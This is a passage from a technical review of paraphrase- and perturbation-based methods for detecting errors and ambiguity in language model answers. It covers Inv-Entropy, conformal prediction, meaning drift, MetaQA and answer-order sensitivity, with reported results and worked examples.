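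5. For each answer, it takes one random step to a similar answer and then one from that answer's question to a similar question. The chance pᵢ that this walk ends at the answer's own question is the i-th diagonal entry of the product P_y × Pₓ.
6. The score is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, averaged over many random picks. A higher score means more uncertainty.

Suppose any two of the ten questions have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 1 with itself. A step from a question then stays at that question with probability 1/8.2, or 0.122, and moves to each of the others with probability 0.098. If all ten answers are the same, each pᵢ is 0.1 and the score is 2.30. If five answers are "Sydney" and five are "Canberra", with a similarity of 0 between the two cities, each pᵢ is 0.102 and the score is 2.33. If all ten answers are unrelated, each pᵢ is 0.122 and the score is 2.57. The differences are small,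 but the score rises as the answers disagree more, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

Despite its name, the score isn't a true entropy, because the ten values of pᵢ come from ten different distributions and needn't add up to 1. It also works as intended only with enough prompts, since −p ln p rises until p reaches about 0.37 and then falls. With only the original prompt and one paraphrase, two identical answers would score 0.69 and two unrelated answers 0.65, so the unrelated answers would look more certain.

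Song and colleagues developed a genetic search called GAAP to produce more varied perturbations. It starts with copies of the question with one keyword deleted or replaced by a synonym, a broader term or a narrower term. In each round, it randomly selects copies, favoring those closest to the original, then cuts them into segments, joins segments from different copies and makes further substitutions. It stops after a fixed number of rounds or once every copy's similarity to the original is below 0.7. The final set includes copies from early and late rounds, so they range from close to the original question to far from it.

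GAAP gave a higher AUROC than ChatGPT's paraphrases on all three question sets where the two were compared, with both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. But many of the prompts GAAP generates aren't paraphrases, and don't even keep the correct answer the same. Replacing "dog" with "animal" can change the answer, and joining segments at random can produce nonsense. GAAP keeps these prompts and relies on the similarity tables to reduce their influence.

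The main results use ChatGPT's paraphrases. These are the AUROCs for GPT-3.5, with the two strongest baselines by average score and semantic entropy for comparison:

| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | Natural Questions | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.579 | 0.679 | 0.661 | 0.518 | 0.589 |
| Degree matrix | 0.734 | 0.672 | 0.616 | 0.608 | 0.678 |
| LUQ | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.675 | 0.648 | 0.662 |
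| Inv-Entropy, one answer per prompt | 0.743 | 0.720 | 0.659 | 0.604 | 0.677 |
| Inv-Entropy, question to answer | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.669 | 0.710 | 0.650 |
| Inv-Entropy | 0.788 | 0.740 | 0.703 | 0.780 | 0.695 |

(MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The degree matrix and LUQ both score the similarity among sampled answers.)

The full method performed best on every question set. But with only one answer per prompt, it beat the better of the two baselines only on TriviaQA, and by less than 0.01. So its advantage depends on asking each paraphrase several times. The table doesn't list the number of answers used for each baseline, so it's hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the inverse calculation and how much from extra calls.

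The comparison with the question-to-answer version is more informative because Song and colleagues changed only the direction of the calculation. Reversing it raised the average AUROC from 0.699 to 0.741, but each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.05, so the gain on a single question set could easily be noise.

Song and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It counts how often a method's uncertainty score rises with each increase in temperature. Over four temperatures from 0.3 to 1.4, Inv-Entropy rose at every step on 19% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 4% for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy takes few distinct values, so it often stays the same between two temperatures and fails the test. The test also has a broader limitation, because a detector that responds to temperature is picking up random variation in sampling, and the confident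 errors that rewording targets may show little of it.

### Sets of answers with a coverage guarantee

Unlike these scores, conformal prediction offers a guarantee about how often it will be wrong. It returns a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A larger set indicates less confidence. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Xin, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to reworded multiple-choice questions.

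The checker first needs a score for how badly each option fits the question. Xin and colleagues generate six paraphrases, estimate the probability of the option under each, and average one minus that probability:

S(x, y) = (1/6) × [(1 − P₁(y)) + … + (1 − P₆(y))]

Giving more weight to paraphrases near the original performed almost the same as the plain average. Taking the worst of the six scores produced sets about 5% to 15% larger.

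The checker then computes the correct option's score for each labelled calibration question and uses these scores to choose a threshold. With 99 such questions and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The set for a new question contains every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 0.6. The six paraphrases give option A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and option B probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. Each option's score is one minus its mean probability, which gives 0.50 for A and 0.58 for B. Both scores are below the threshold, so the set contains both options. A checker who saw only the first paraphrase, where B has a probability of 0.1, would have no reason to consider B.

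The guarantee holds on average over questions, so the sets for hard questions may contain the right answer less than 90% of the time. It requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint distribution. This holds if the calibration questions and the new question come from the same source and go through the same steps. It can fail if the calibration questions keep their original wording but users or another program reword the new ones.

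Xin and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives this mismatch under a condition they call distributional closedness. Paraphrasing a paraphrase must produce the same distribution of wordings as paraphrasing the original question. A real paraphraser is unlikely to do this exactly, because each round can move a little further from the source. If the two distributions differ by ε on average (in total variation, the largest difference in probability they give to any event), then coverage can change by at most

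m × ε

where m is the number of paraphrases. With six paraphrases and an ε of 0.01, coverage might fall from 90% to 84%. With an ε of 0.15, the bound is 0.9 and guarantees nothing.

The condition is therefore hard to verify, and Xin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established it for their own system, which uses separate procedures for rewording the test questions and for writing the six paraphrases. When they reworded only the test questions for Qwen3 8B, the sets contained the right answer for 85.5% of questions on MMLU, 87.6% on a dialogue dataset and between 89% and 93% on three other datasets. On MMLU, the sets missed the right answer 14.5% of the time, compared with the 10% implied by the 90% figure.

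The main tests used seven sets of 10,000 questions, two of them medical, and added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to the options so that every question had six. In most tests, the paraphrase-aware method produced smaller sets than its baselines, which included a version of SPUQ adapted to score each option. But paraphrasing was responsible for very little of the improvement. Xin and colleagues don't take the probabilities directly from the language model. They train a small neural network, called a proxy, to predict the correct option from the model's internal activity. These are averages over five question sets for Qwen3 8B, with only the test questions reworded:

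| Source of the probabilities | Versions of the question | Coverage | Average set size | Options that change after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 1 | 91.4% | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Language model | 6 | 86.1% | 2.04 | 0.58 |
| Proxy trained on original questions | 1 | 89.6% | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Proxy trained on paraphrases too | 1 | 90.0% | 1.36 | 0.20 |
| Proxy trained on paraphrases too | 6 | 89.8% | 1.33 | 0.17 |

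(The last column counts how many options enter or leave the set when someone rewords the question.)

The proxy cut the average set from 2.89 options to 1.37 without any paraphrases, partly because it is more accurate. It chose the right option for 79.8% of the reworded questions, compared with 65.7% for the language model's own probabilities. Using six paraphrases instead of one version of the question reduced the average set by only another 0.03 options. The paraphrases were more useful for making the sets stable, reducing the number of options that changed after rewording by 16%.

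The two rows with six versions use the same number of paraphrases, so comparing them is a fair test of the proxy. Comparisons between six versions and one are not equal, because six versions take more model calls. However, resampling the same prompt would make little sense as a control, because the method reads the probabilities of all the options directly and would get the same numbers each time.

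The proxy also limits who can use the method, because training it requires labelled questions and access to the model's internal activity. The main tests used 4,000 labelled questions per set for training and another 3,000 for calibration, though using only 5% to 10% of the training questions gave similar results. For closed models, Xin and colleagues tested a version that uses only the option probabilities. Its coverage on reworded questions fell short of 90% on three of the five sets, with a low of 87.8%.

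Writing the paraphrases took 67% to 97% of the full method's running time. On one Nvidia B200, a data-centre processor, with questions processed one at a time, an MMLU question took 20 milliseconds with the language model's own probabilities and 1,627 milliseconds with the full method, about 83 times as long. Processing 16 questions together lowered the ratio, but the full method still took 23 times as long in the most favourable test. If the paraphrases and the model's internal activity are already stored, the remaining work takes at most 0.2 milliseconds.

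Using fewer paraphrases doesn't always save much time. When questions were processed one at a time, two paraphrases took 1,600 milliseconds, almost as long as six, but in batches of 16 they took about half as long as six. On MMLU, the average set size was 1.92 with two paraphrases, 1.86 with four and 1.88 with six, so two were nearly as good. For most users, the extra stability from six probably isn't worth the extra time.

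### Scoring the claims in a long answer

A biography or report can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single score for the whole text isn't much use. Resampling the whole text doesn't solve this, because a second biography of the same person may mention different facts in a different order, and most of that variation is unrelated to the first one's accuracy.

Farquhar and colleagues extended semantic entropy to long text by checking each claim separately. A language model splits the text into factual claims. For each claim, it writes several questions that the claim would answer. The original model answers each question several times without seeing the text. The method then groups these answers and the original claim by meaning and computes the semantic entropy for each question. The claim's score is the average entropy over its questions.

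Suppose a biography claims that Marie Curie was born in Kraków, when she was actually born in Warsaw. The questions might be "In which city was Marie Curie born?", "What was Marie Curie's birthplace?" and "Where did Marie Curie's life begin?" The model answers each question three times. For each of the first two questions, all three answers are "Warsaw". Adding the claim's "Kraków" to them gives two groups with shares of 0.75 and 0.25, for an entropy of 0.56. For the third question, all three answers are "Kraków", which matches the claim, so the entropy is 0. The claim's score is the mean of the three entropies, 0.37.

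Without the claim, the answers to each question in this example would be unanimous and the score would be 0, even though the answers to two of the questions contradict the text. Pooling the answers, as in Semantic Reformulation Entropy, would also reveal the conflict, but only if all the questions ask for the same thing. For the claim "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867", one question might ask for the city and another for the year, and pooling would count "Warsaw" and "1867" as a disagreement. Averaging the entropies avoids this. Neither approach detects the error if the model answers "Kraków" to every question.

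Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, return to resampling the whole text but still score each claim. They link each claim to the sampled texts that imply it, then arrange the resulting network in a hierarchy of groups. A claim gets a low uncertainty score if it is near the dense centre of the network, with support from many samples, and a high score if it is at the edge. Their tests of long answers used DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, much newer models than those in the SPUQ experiments.

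This approach can penalise a true but minor fact, because a sampled text that leaves the fact out doesn't imply it. Asking directly about the claim avoids this problem but takes many more calls. For a text with 20 claims, three questions per claim and three answers per question add up to 180 short answers, plus the calls that split the text and write the questions. Resampling ten texts takes ten calls to the original model, but each call produces much more text, and a separate check must then compare every claim with every sample. For long answers, a fair comparison of the computation used must therefore count tokens as well as calls.

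## What goes wrong when a paraphrase changes the meaning?

Meaning drift occurs when a paraphrase unintentionally changes a prompt's meaning. It can make the model's answers to the two prompts disagree when the original answer is right (a false alarm), or agree when the original answer is wrong (a hidden error).

### Six kinds of drift

| Failure | Original | Paraphrase | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
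| Lost constraint | "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?" | The same question without "in the US" | False alarm |
| Altered number or name | "What is 15% of 80?" | "What is 50% of 80?" | False alarm |
| Reversed polarity | "Did the bill pass?" | "Did the bill fail?" | Both |
| Shifted presupposition | "Is the museum open?" | "Has the museum reopened?" | Both |
| Ambiguity resolved | "What is the lowest number on the FM dial?" | "What is the lowest FM frequency in the United States?" | Hidden error |
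| Step given away | Someone has five pen pals and stops writing to two | "the remaining 3" | Usually neither |

A lost constraint or an altered number usually changes the correct answer. The Lloyd Webber question refers to *Sunset Boulevard*, which had opened in London earlier in 1993, so no musical fits the version without "in the US". A model that handles both versions well will reply differently to each, and the difference will count against its correct first answer. Such changes rarely hide a wrong answer to an open-ended question, because that answer would have to match the one given to the altered version.

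When a paraphrase reverses the polarity of a yes-or-no question, a model can easily give the same answer to both versions, so comparing the answers alone can hide errors as well as raise false alarms. SAC3 guards against both problems by comparing each answer together with its question.

Rewording "Is the museum open?" as "Has the museum reopened?" adds the assumption that the museum closed. If it never closed, a model that correctly answered yes to the first question may reply "No, it never closed" to the second, which a careless judge could read as a contradiction. A model that wrongly answered no to the first question may accept the assumption and repeat its error.

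Singh, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, found the pen-pal example among paraphrases written by Qwen3-4B, a small model. As with the reworded prime-number question, giving away a correct step does little harm to error detection. But a paraphrase that adds a wrong step, such as "the remaining 4", can make the model contradict a right answer. If the paraphrasing model also wrote the original answer, it may have made the same mistake there, and the paraphrase will then hide the error.

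### How common is drift?

Singh and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write two paraphrases of each of 200 questions, telling it to preserve every number, name, the structure and the correct answer. The numbers in 13 of the 400 paraphrases (3.25%) differed from those in the original questions, but the quantities were equivalent. For example, "a decade" became "10 years" and "triple digits" became "above 99".

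Singh and colleagues conclude that drift is rare, but their test can only detect drift that changes the list of numbers. It would miss a lost condition, a changed name, or a swap of two people's ages, which leaves the list the same. Annotators in Faghih and colleagues' study compared whole questions and disagreed with the automatic filters on up to 7.6% of pairs.

The same audit also found that six paraphrases stopped mid-sentence, probably because of a 96-token limit. All six were versions of GSM8K word problems, which often put the question in the last sentence, so cutting off the end can remove it.

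The other problem was that the two paraphrases were the same for 138 of the 200 questions, so the second added no evidence. Eight GSM8K questions had rewordings so exact that greedy decoding guaranteed agreement. Repetition doesn't change the meaning, but it can hide an error by making one test look like several.

### How much does drift distort a score?

Suppose a checker uses ten paraphrases per question, and each has an independent 10% chance of changing the question's meaning. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If paraphrases with a changed meaning always get a different answer, a rule that flags any disagreement will flag at least 65% of right answers, even if the model answers every version correctly.

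An average is less sensitive. Let s be the probability that the answer to a sound paraphrase contradicts the original answer, t the same probability for a drifted paraphrase, and d the share of paraphrases that drift. The expected score is

(1 − d) × s + d × t

This differs from s by d × |t − s|. Since s and t both lie between 0 and 1, the difference can't exceed d, which is 0.1 here. Suppose sound paraphrases contradict right answers 10% of the time and wrong answers 40% of the time, while drifted ones always contradict. The expected scores rise from 0.10 to 0.19 for right answers and from 0.40 to 0.46 for wrong ones. The gap between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.27, so the score still helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

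The limit of 0.1 applies to the expected score, and the score for a single question can be higher. About 7% of the time, three or more of a question's ten paraphrases will have drifted, which can raise its score by 0.3 or more. Flagging an answer only after three contradictions instead of one would therefore cut the rate of false alarms caused by drift alone from 65% to 7%, but it would miss errors that only one or two paraphrases expose.

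The result is different if drift clusters on certain questions. In the extreme case, all ten paraphrases have drifted for 10% of questions, and none have for the rest. Drift then makes the any-disagreement rule raise false alarms on only 10% of right answers, but the average disagreement for those questions can rise from 0 to 1. Averaging reduces the effect of scattered drift, but it can't help when every paraphrase of a question has drifted.

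### Separating ambiguity from ignorance

Some questions have more than one correct answer before anyone rewords them. For example, the lowest number on the FM dial is about 88 in the United States and 76 in Japan. If the question doesn't name a country, even a model that can produce both numbers has no basis for choosing the one the user wants.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data, so a better model couldn't remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, so better training could reduce it. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, try to separate the two by changing the question's meaning on purpose. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, such as "in the United States" and "in Japan". The model under test then answers the question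 several times with each clarification attached.

They split the entropy of the pooled answers as follows:

H(all answers) = I(answer; clarification) + average H(answers to one clarification)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much the answer depends on the clarification. Hou and colleagues treat it as the uncertainty due to ambiguity. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once the question is clear. Here are two imaginary models that produce the same pooled answers:

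| Model | Answers for the US | Answers for Japan | Total entropy | Between clarifications | Within clarifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both facts | Always 88 | Always 76 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Guesses | 88 or 76, equally often | 88 or 76, equally often | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

The first model needs to know which country the user means. The second needs the facts, and clarifying the question won't help it.

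Hou and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 with two sets of inputs. AmbigQA contains real search questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. AmbigInst contains ambiguous instructions that Hou and colleagues generated with ChatGPT. The AUROCs below measure how well each method separates ambiguous inputs from clear ones, so they are not comparable with figures for detecting errors:

| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
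|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy of answers to the original | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Asking the model whether the input is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Clarifications written by a GPT model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Clarifications supplied with the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

On AmbigQA, semantic entropy was barely better than chance, so scattered answers to one wording are a weak sign that the question is ambiguous. Clarifications helped a lot, but those written by a model did much worse than those supplied with the dataset. The main difficulty is finding the possible readings, some of which are apparent only to someone who has read a Wikipedia article on the subject. AmbigInst is easier because its ambiguities are deliberately obvious.

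The split also depends on the clarifications being complete. If the clarifications cover only countries, but the user might also be asking about a particular old radio, the formula will count the remaining ambiguity as ignorance. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their second term matches epistemic uncertainty only if all aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input.

### Does rewording remove the ambiguity?

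A paraphraser may clarify a question without being asked to. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, argue that a language model has to interpret a question before rewording it. If the question has two readings, the model tends to pick one and write it into the paraphrase. The answers then agree because all the paraphrases have the same reading.

An alternative to paraphrasing is to make small edits without interpreting the question. One version uses the model's internal signals to find the words that most affect its output, then masks, deletes or replaces them. Another needs no access to the model's internals and uses fixed rules to swap in dictionary synonyms, expand contractions, add a prefix such as "Hey so", or change "Who" to "Which person".

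They compared the first version with free paraphrasing on AQuA, a set of questions about photographs, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The AUROCs are again for detecting ambiguity:

| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original question only | 0.644 |
| Paraphrases by a language model | 0.637 |
| Small edits to important words | 0.708 |

Most of the fall from 0.708 to 0.637 reflects the advantage of the small edits rather than a loss of information. Free paraphrasing scored only 0.007 below resampling the original question, so it added nothing useful and removed little. Better evidence for Chen and colleagues' argument is that paraphrasing lowered the average uncertainty score of ambiguous questions below its level without any perturbation, as would happen if the paraphrases kept only one reading of each question. But the test covers only one small model and one kind of question.

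In another comparison, they either applied their fixed rules automatically or gave the same rules to a language model as instructions. The automatic version had a slightly higher AUROC on all four datasets, by 0.013 to 0.040.

Small edits aren't a dependable way to find ambiguity either. On AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage attached, the fixed rules scored 0.630 with Qwen3 4B but only 0.501 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.516 with Gemma 3 27B. The passage may have led the model to the same reading regardless of the wording. A synonym rule can also remove the ambiguity. Chen and colleagues take synonyms from a word's most common sense, so the edited question can take on that sense even if the user meant another.

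On AQuA with Gemma 3 27B, where the rules had their best result (an AUROC of 0.790), the detector missed 164 of 540 ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged 46 of 180 clear ones. In 154 of the missed cases, the question didn't make clear which person or object it was about, and the model often seems to have answered about the most prominent one. Of the 46 false positives, 22 were counting questions. Their answers probably varied because the model was bad at counting, and the detector treated that variation as a sign of ambiguity.

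When a paraphraser picks one reading of a question, its paraphrases all have the same meaning, so disagreement among the answers is more likely to reflect a weakness in the model. But if the paraphraser and the model both interpret the question as if the user lives in the United States, "88" will pass every check, and a user in Japan will get a wrong answer with high confidence. The usual filters, which compare meanings, may miss this because they can interpret the question the same way, and similarity scores are even less likely to catch it. Chen and colleagues report average similarities of 0.883 to 0.999 between the original and edited inputs, but the inputs for text questions include the unchanged passage, which raises the scores.

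### Is disagreement a sign of ignorance?

Researchers disagree about what to call the spread of answers across paraphrases. Gao and colleagues treat it as epistemic uncertainty, because small changes in wording reveal weaknesses in what the model has learned. Cox and colleagues also call the uncertainty between prompts epistemic, and they call the uncertainty within a prompt aleatoric. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly holds that resampling mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, while perturbation adds information about epistemic uncertainty.

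Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, measure nearly the same thing and call it input ambiguity. They compute the semantic entropy of answers to five paraphrases of a question, and suggest that a high value means the question is underspecified and may need clarification. For other sources of uncertainty, they measure disagreement among five slightly retrained copies of the model, which is meant to show gaps in its knowledge, and disagreement among five answers to one prompt, which shows randomness in decoding.

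The label matters because it suggests a remedy. If the model lacks knowledge, the user should look the answer up or give the model a source. If the question is ambiguous, the user should say what they meant.

The Lloyd Webber question is a poor example of input ambiguity because it specifies a composer, a country and a date, and has one answer. Taparia and colleagues give it an input-ambiguity score of 0.72, which is what a four-to-one split among five answers would produce with base-2 logarithms. Asking the user for clarification wouldn't help. The more likely causes are the model's uncertain knowledge and slight changes in meaning between paraphrases, two of which replace "musical" with the broader words "creation" and "show".

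Their other example really is ambiguous. "What was Walter Matthau's first movie?" could refer to his first credited role or his first appearance on screen. Gemma 3 27B consistently answered "The Gangster", but the reference answer is *The Kentuckian*. If the model meant *Gangster Story*, which came out several years after *The Kentuckian*, it was wrong under both readings. So even when a question is ambiguous, the model's error can have another cause.

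Taparia and colleagues also tested how well each score detects wrong answers. These are the AUROCs:

| Question set and model | Paraphrases | Retrained copies | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On TriviaQA, the "knowledge" score was no better than chance, while the "ambiguity" score was useful. This makes it hard to believe that the first score measures what the model doesn't know and the second measures only how unclear the question is. Ambiguity could explain some of the second score's success, since an answer to an unintended reading of the question is marked wrong.

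The GSM8K results are probably unreliable. Taparia and colleagues marked an answer correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer, which is a poor way to grade arithmetic. The ECEs of 0.81 to 0.93 also look implausible for Gemma, since similar models normally solve most of these problems.

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" don't fit the measurements well in either scheme. If a model hasn't learned the date of a battle and guesses among three, its answers will vary when resampled. That uncertainty is normally called epistemic, but Cox and colleagues would count it as aleatoric because the wording stays the same. Conversely, disagreement across paraphrases can come from ambiguity, which is aleatoric in the usual sense. Taparia and colleagues accept that their three sources overlap, since an ambiguous prompt can also make repeated answers vary more.

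The between-prompt part of the uncertainty measures different things depending on how the checker varies the prompt. Hou and colleagues used clarifications to detect ambiguity and paraphrases to detect mistakes, pooling the answers in the same way. The mutual information in their formula measures how much the answer depends on the reading of the question when the prompts are clarifications, but on the wording and any change in meaning when they are paraphrases. With paraphrases, the total entropy had an AUROC of 0.723 on 200 questions from Natural Questions, compared with 0.638 for semantic entropy.

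A checker could separate ambiguity in the question from weakness in the model by clarifying the question before paraphrasing it. Suppose all the paraphrases that specify the United States get "88", while those that specify Japan get a mixture of "76" and "88". The difference between the countries comes from the ambiguity of the original question, but the disagreement among the paraphrases that specify Japan points to a weakness in the model, provided that those paraphrases are equivalent.

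### Changing the meaning on purpose

A change of meaning is harmless to a check if its effect on the answer is known in advance. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* uses this idea in a method called MetaQA, which rewrites the answer instead of the question:

1. The model gives a short answer, such as "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan."
2. It writes several versions with the same meaning and several with the opposite meaning, such as "The most popular sport in Japan is not baseball."
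3. In separate prompts, it judges whether each version is true, with "Yes", "No" or "Not sure".
4. A "No" to a version with the same meaning or a "Yes" to an opposite counts as 1, "Not sure" counts as 0.5, and the expected reply counts as 0. The score is the average.

Suppose there are five versions that keep the answer's meaning and five that reverse it. The model accepts four of the first five and is unsure about the fifth, then wrongly accepts two of the opposites. The score is (0.5 + 2) / 10, or 0.25. MetaQA flags an answer at 0.5 or above by default, so it doesn't flag this one.

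The opposites protect against a model that tends to answer "Yes" to any statement. If it answers "Yes" to all ten versions, it scores 0.5 and MetaQA flags the answer. Without the opposites, it would score 0 and seem certain. But a model that always answers "Yes" would score 0.5 on every answer, so the score still wouldn't distinguish true answers from false ones.

The method depends on exact opposites. "Football is the most popular sport in Japan" differs from the baseball claim, but both could be false. A model that rejected it would get a score of 0, meaning no contradiction, even if the original answer were wrong. A double negative can cause the reverse problem by restoring the original meaning, so a correct "Yes" counts as a contradiction. The prompt for writing opposites includes warnings against both mistakes. Faulty versions still occur, and MetaQA's precision became less stable across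 repeated runs when the threshold was above 0.7. With ten versions and a threshold of 0.8, three faulty ones are enough for a false answer to go undetected.

The developers compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT on three question sets. For GPT-4o, MetaQA caught an average of 50.4% of false answers, and 69.9% of the answers it flagged were false. The figures for SelfCheckGPT were 30.6% and 62.5%. MetaQA's advantage may come partly from the settings, since the paper describes running all the models at a temperature of 0.1, which would make SelfCheckGPT's resampled answers nearly identical. MetaQA also asks the model to judge statements instead of answering again. A fairer test of the rewriting would compare MetaQA with asking the model ten times whether its unaltered answer is true.

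Probabilities allow a more precise test. If a claim has an 80% chance of being true, its exact opposite must have a 20% chance. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) applied this rule to simulations of how opinions spread. Each simulated person is a language model that receives a claim, its own previous probability for the claim and its neighbours' probabilities, and outputs a new probability. Imel and Qi replaced the claim with its exact opposite and every probability p with 1 − p. The two prompts contain the same information, so the two new probabilities should add up to one.

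Qwen3-4B's paired reports added up to 1.18 on average across 2,304 cases from a running simulation, and to 1.19 across 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations. When Imel and Qi restored a source document to the simulation prompts, the average sum fell to 0.89, so the model doesn't always lean towards the claim it is given. Averages can also hide errors, since sums of 1.4 and 0.6 average to one. For the real claims, the sums were 0.33 away from one on average, although the average sum was only 0.19 too high.

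Imel and Qi then built 24 small scenarios with exactly two outcomes, such as a token that is either red or blue, and tested Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. Replacing a claim with its opposite produced a discrepancy two to ten times as large as the change caused by an ordinary paraphrase. So a model can give stable answers to paraphrases while contradicting itself about the opposite claim. The comparison is imperfect because the opposite version also changes every number in the prompt. The failures were uneven. When the prompt included evidence about the outcome, 215 of Qwen's 288 pairs added up exactly.

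Repeated sampling didn't remove the discrepancy. With evidence in the prompt, Qwen gave the same report in all 80 samples of each prompt. The word "not" didn't cause the discrepancy either, because the main tests described both outcomes positively, as "red" and "blue".

A sum of one doesn't make either report accurate. A model that gives a false claim a probability of 0.9 and its opposite 0.1 passes the test, as does a model that always says 0.5. But when the sum is wrong, at least one report must be wrong, and the checker can average the two:

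R = (q₀ + 1 − q₁) / 2

Here q₀ is the report for the claim and q₁ the report for its opposite. If the model gives 0.8 for "red" and 0.5 for "blue", the repaired probability of red is 0.65. If the token is red, the squared errors of the two reports are 0.04 and 0.25, which average 0.145, and the squared error of the repaired probability is about 0.123. For any fixed pair of reports, the repaired probability's squared error is lower than the pair's average by a quarter of the squared discrepancy (0.3² / 4 = 0.0225 here). But the report for "red" had a smaller error than the repaired probability, and nobody could have known that without knowing the colour. In simulations that fed the repaired probabilities into the next round, the repair beat the better of the two wordings at the end for only one of the three models.

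## Do reordered context and irrelevant details reveal errors too?

A checker can also keep the question's wording and either reorder the surrounding context or add an irrelevant detail. Neither method needs a paraphraser, so both avoid a major source of unintended changes in meaning. But the order of sentences can carry information, and a detail that looks irrelevant may affect the correct answer.

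### Shuffled answer options

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question should rarely matter. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested this on GPT-4 and InstructGPT, both long since superseded. They measured accuracy with the options in their original order, then worked out how low and how high it could go if someone who knew the answers chose the order:

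| Question set | Options | GPT-4, original order | GPT-4, worst to best | InstructGPT, original order | InstructGPT, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | 3 | 92.3% | 84.2–97.3% | 64.0% | 24.6–98.7% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 5 | 84.3% | 71.7–94.6% | 72.3% | 48.3–91.4% |
| High school chemistry | 4 | 71.9% | 48.3–90.1% | 44.8% | 16.3–82.8% |
| Professional law | 4 | 66.1% | 53.4–78.2% | 48.6% | 23.7–74.3% |
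| Abstract algebra | 4 | 57.0% | 27.0–80.0% | 33.0% | 2.0–72.0% |

These ranges show the worst case, not the effect of a typical shuffle. A model that always picked option A would have a range of 0% to 100%, although its accuracy would hardly change between random shuffles.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that the order of the options affects a model's answer when the model is uncertain between its top two or three options and also favours certain positions. On CSQA, GPT-4 scored 84.2% when they kept only the two options it ranked highest and 84.3% with all five, so the other three had little effect on its accuracy. When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions, but this is weak evidence without the figure for the other questions.

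Some of these questions are ambiguous. When asked what most items in retail stores are, even when they are on sale, both models switched between "overpriced" and "expensive". A changed answer in such a case is as much a sign of a flawed question as of a flawed model.

The effect was smaller in the stronger model. *Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) similarly found that swapping two wrong options changed GPT-3.5's accuracy more than GPT-4's.

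A checker who shuffles the answer options has to compare the text of the chosen options, not their letters. If the model picks B both times but B now stands for something else, its answer has changed. The checker also has to rewrite options such as "both A and C" after a shuffle, or their letters will refer to the wrong options.

### Premises and passages in a new order

The premises "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A is true" imply that C is true, in any order. Chen, Chi and colleagues built logic problems of this kind out of nonsense words in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024). Each proof needed between 4 and 12 rules, and an answer counted as correct only if every step was valid. They used greedy decoding, so sampling noise can't explain the differences between premise orders.

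All four models did best when the rules appeared in the order in which the proof uses them. With 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo proved 96.5% of conclusions in that order and between 76.0% and 84.5% in the others. Reversing the order lowered PaLM 2-L's rate from 88.0% to 57.5%. The models tended to apply rules in the order they appeared, and when the next rule didn't apply yet, they sometimes invented a fact so that it would. Invented facts made 8.5% of PaLM 2-L's proofs wrong in the best order and 30.0% in the reversed order.

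Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 maths problems from GSM8K. In one problem, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses ten of the bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. He ends up with 240 $5 bills. The reordered version mentions the lost bills last but still places the loss on the way home. All four models solved the original but failed the reordered version. One error was to subtract ten $5 bills at the end and answer 290.

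People usually tell events in the order they happened, so the new order is misleading even though the wording still makes the sequence clear. Without a phrase like "while getting home", the reordering would have changed the correct answer. Chen and colleagues excluded problems that could not be safely reordered, and a checker needs to do the same. Shuffling the sentences in a chronology, a recipe or a patient's history can change the meaning, as a bad paraphrase can.

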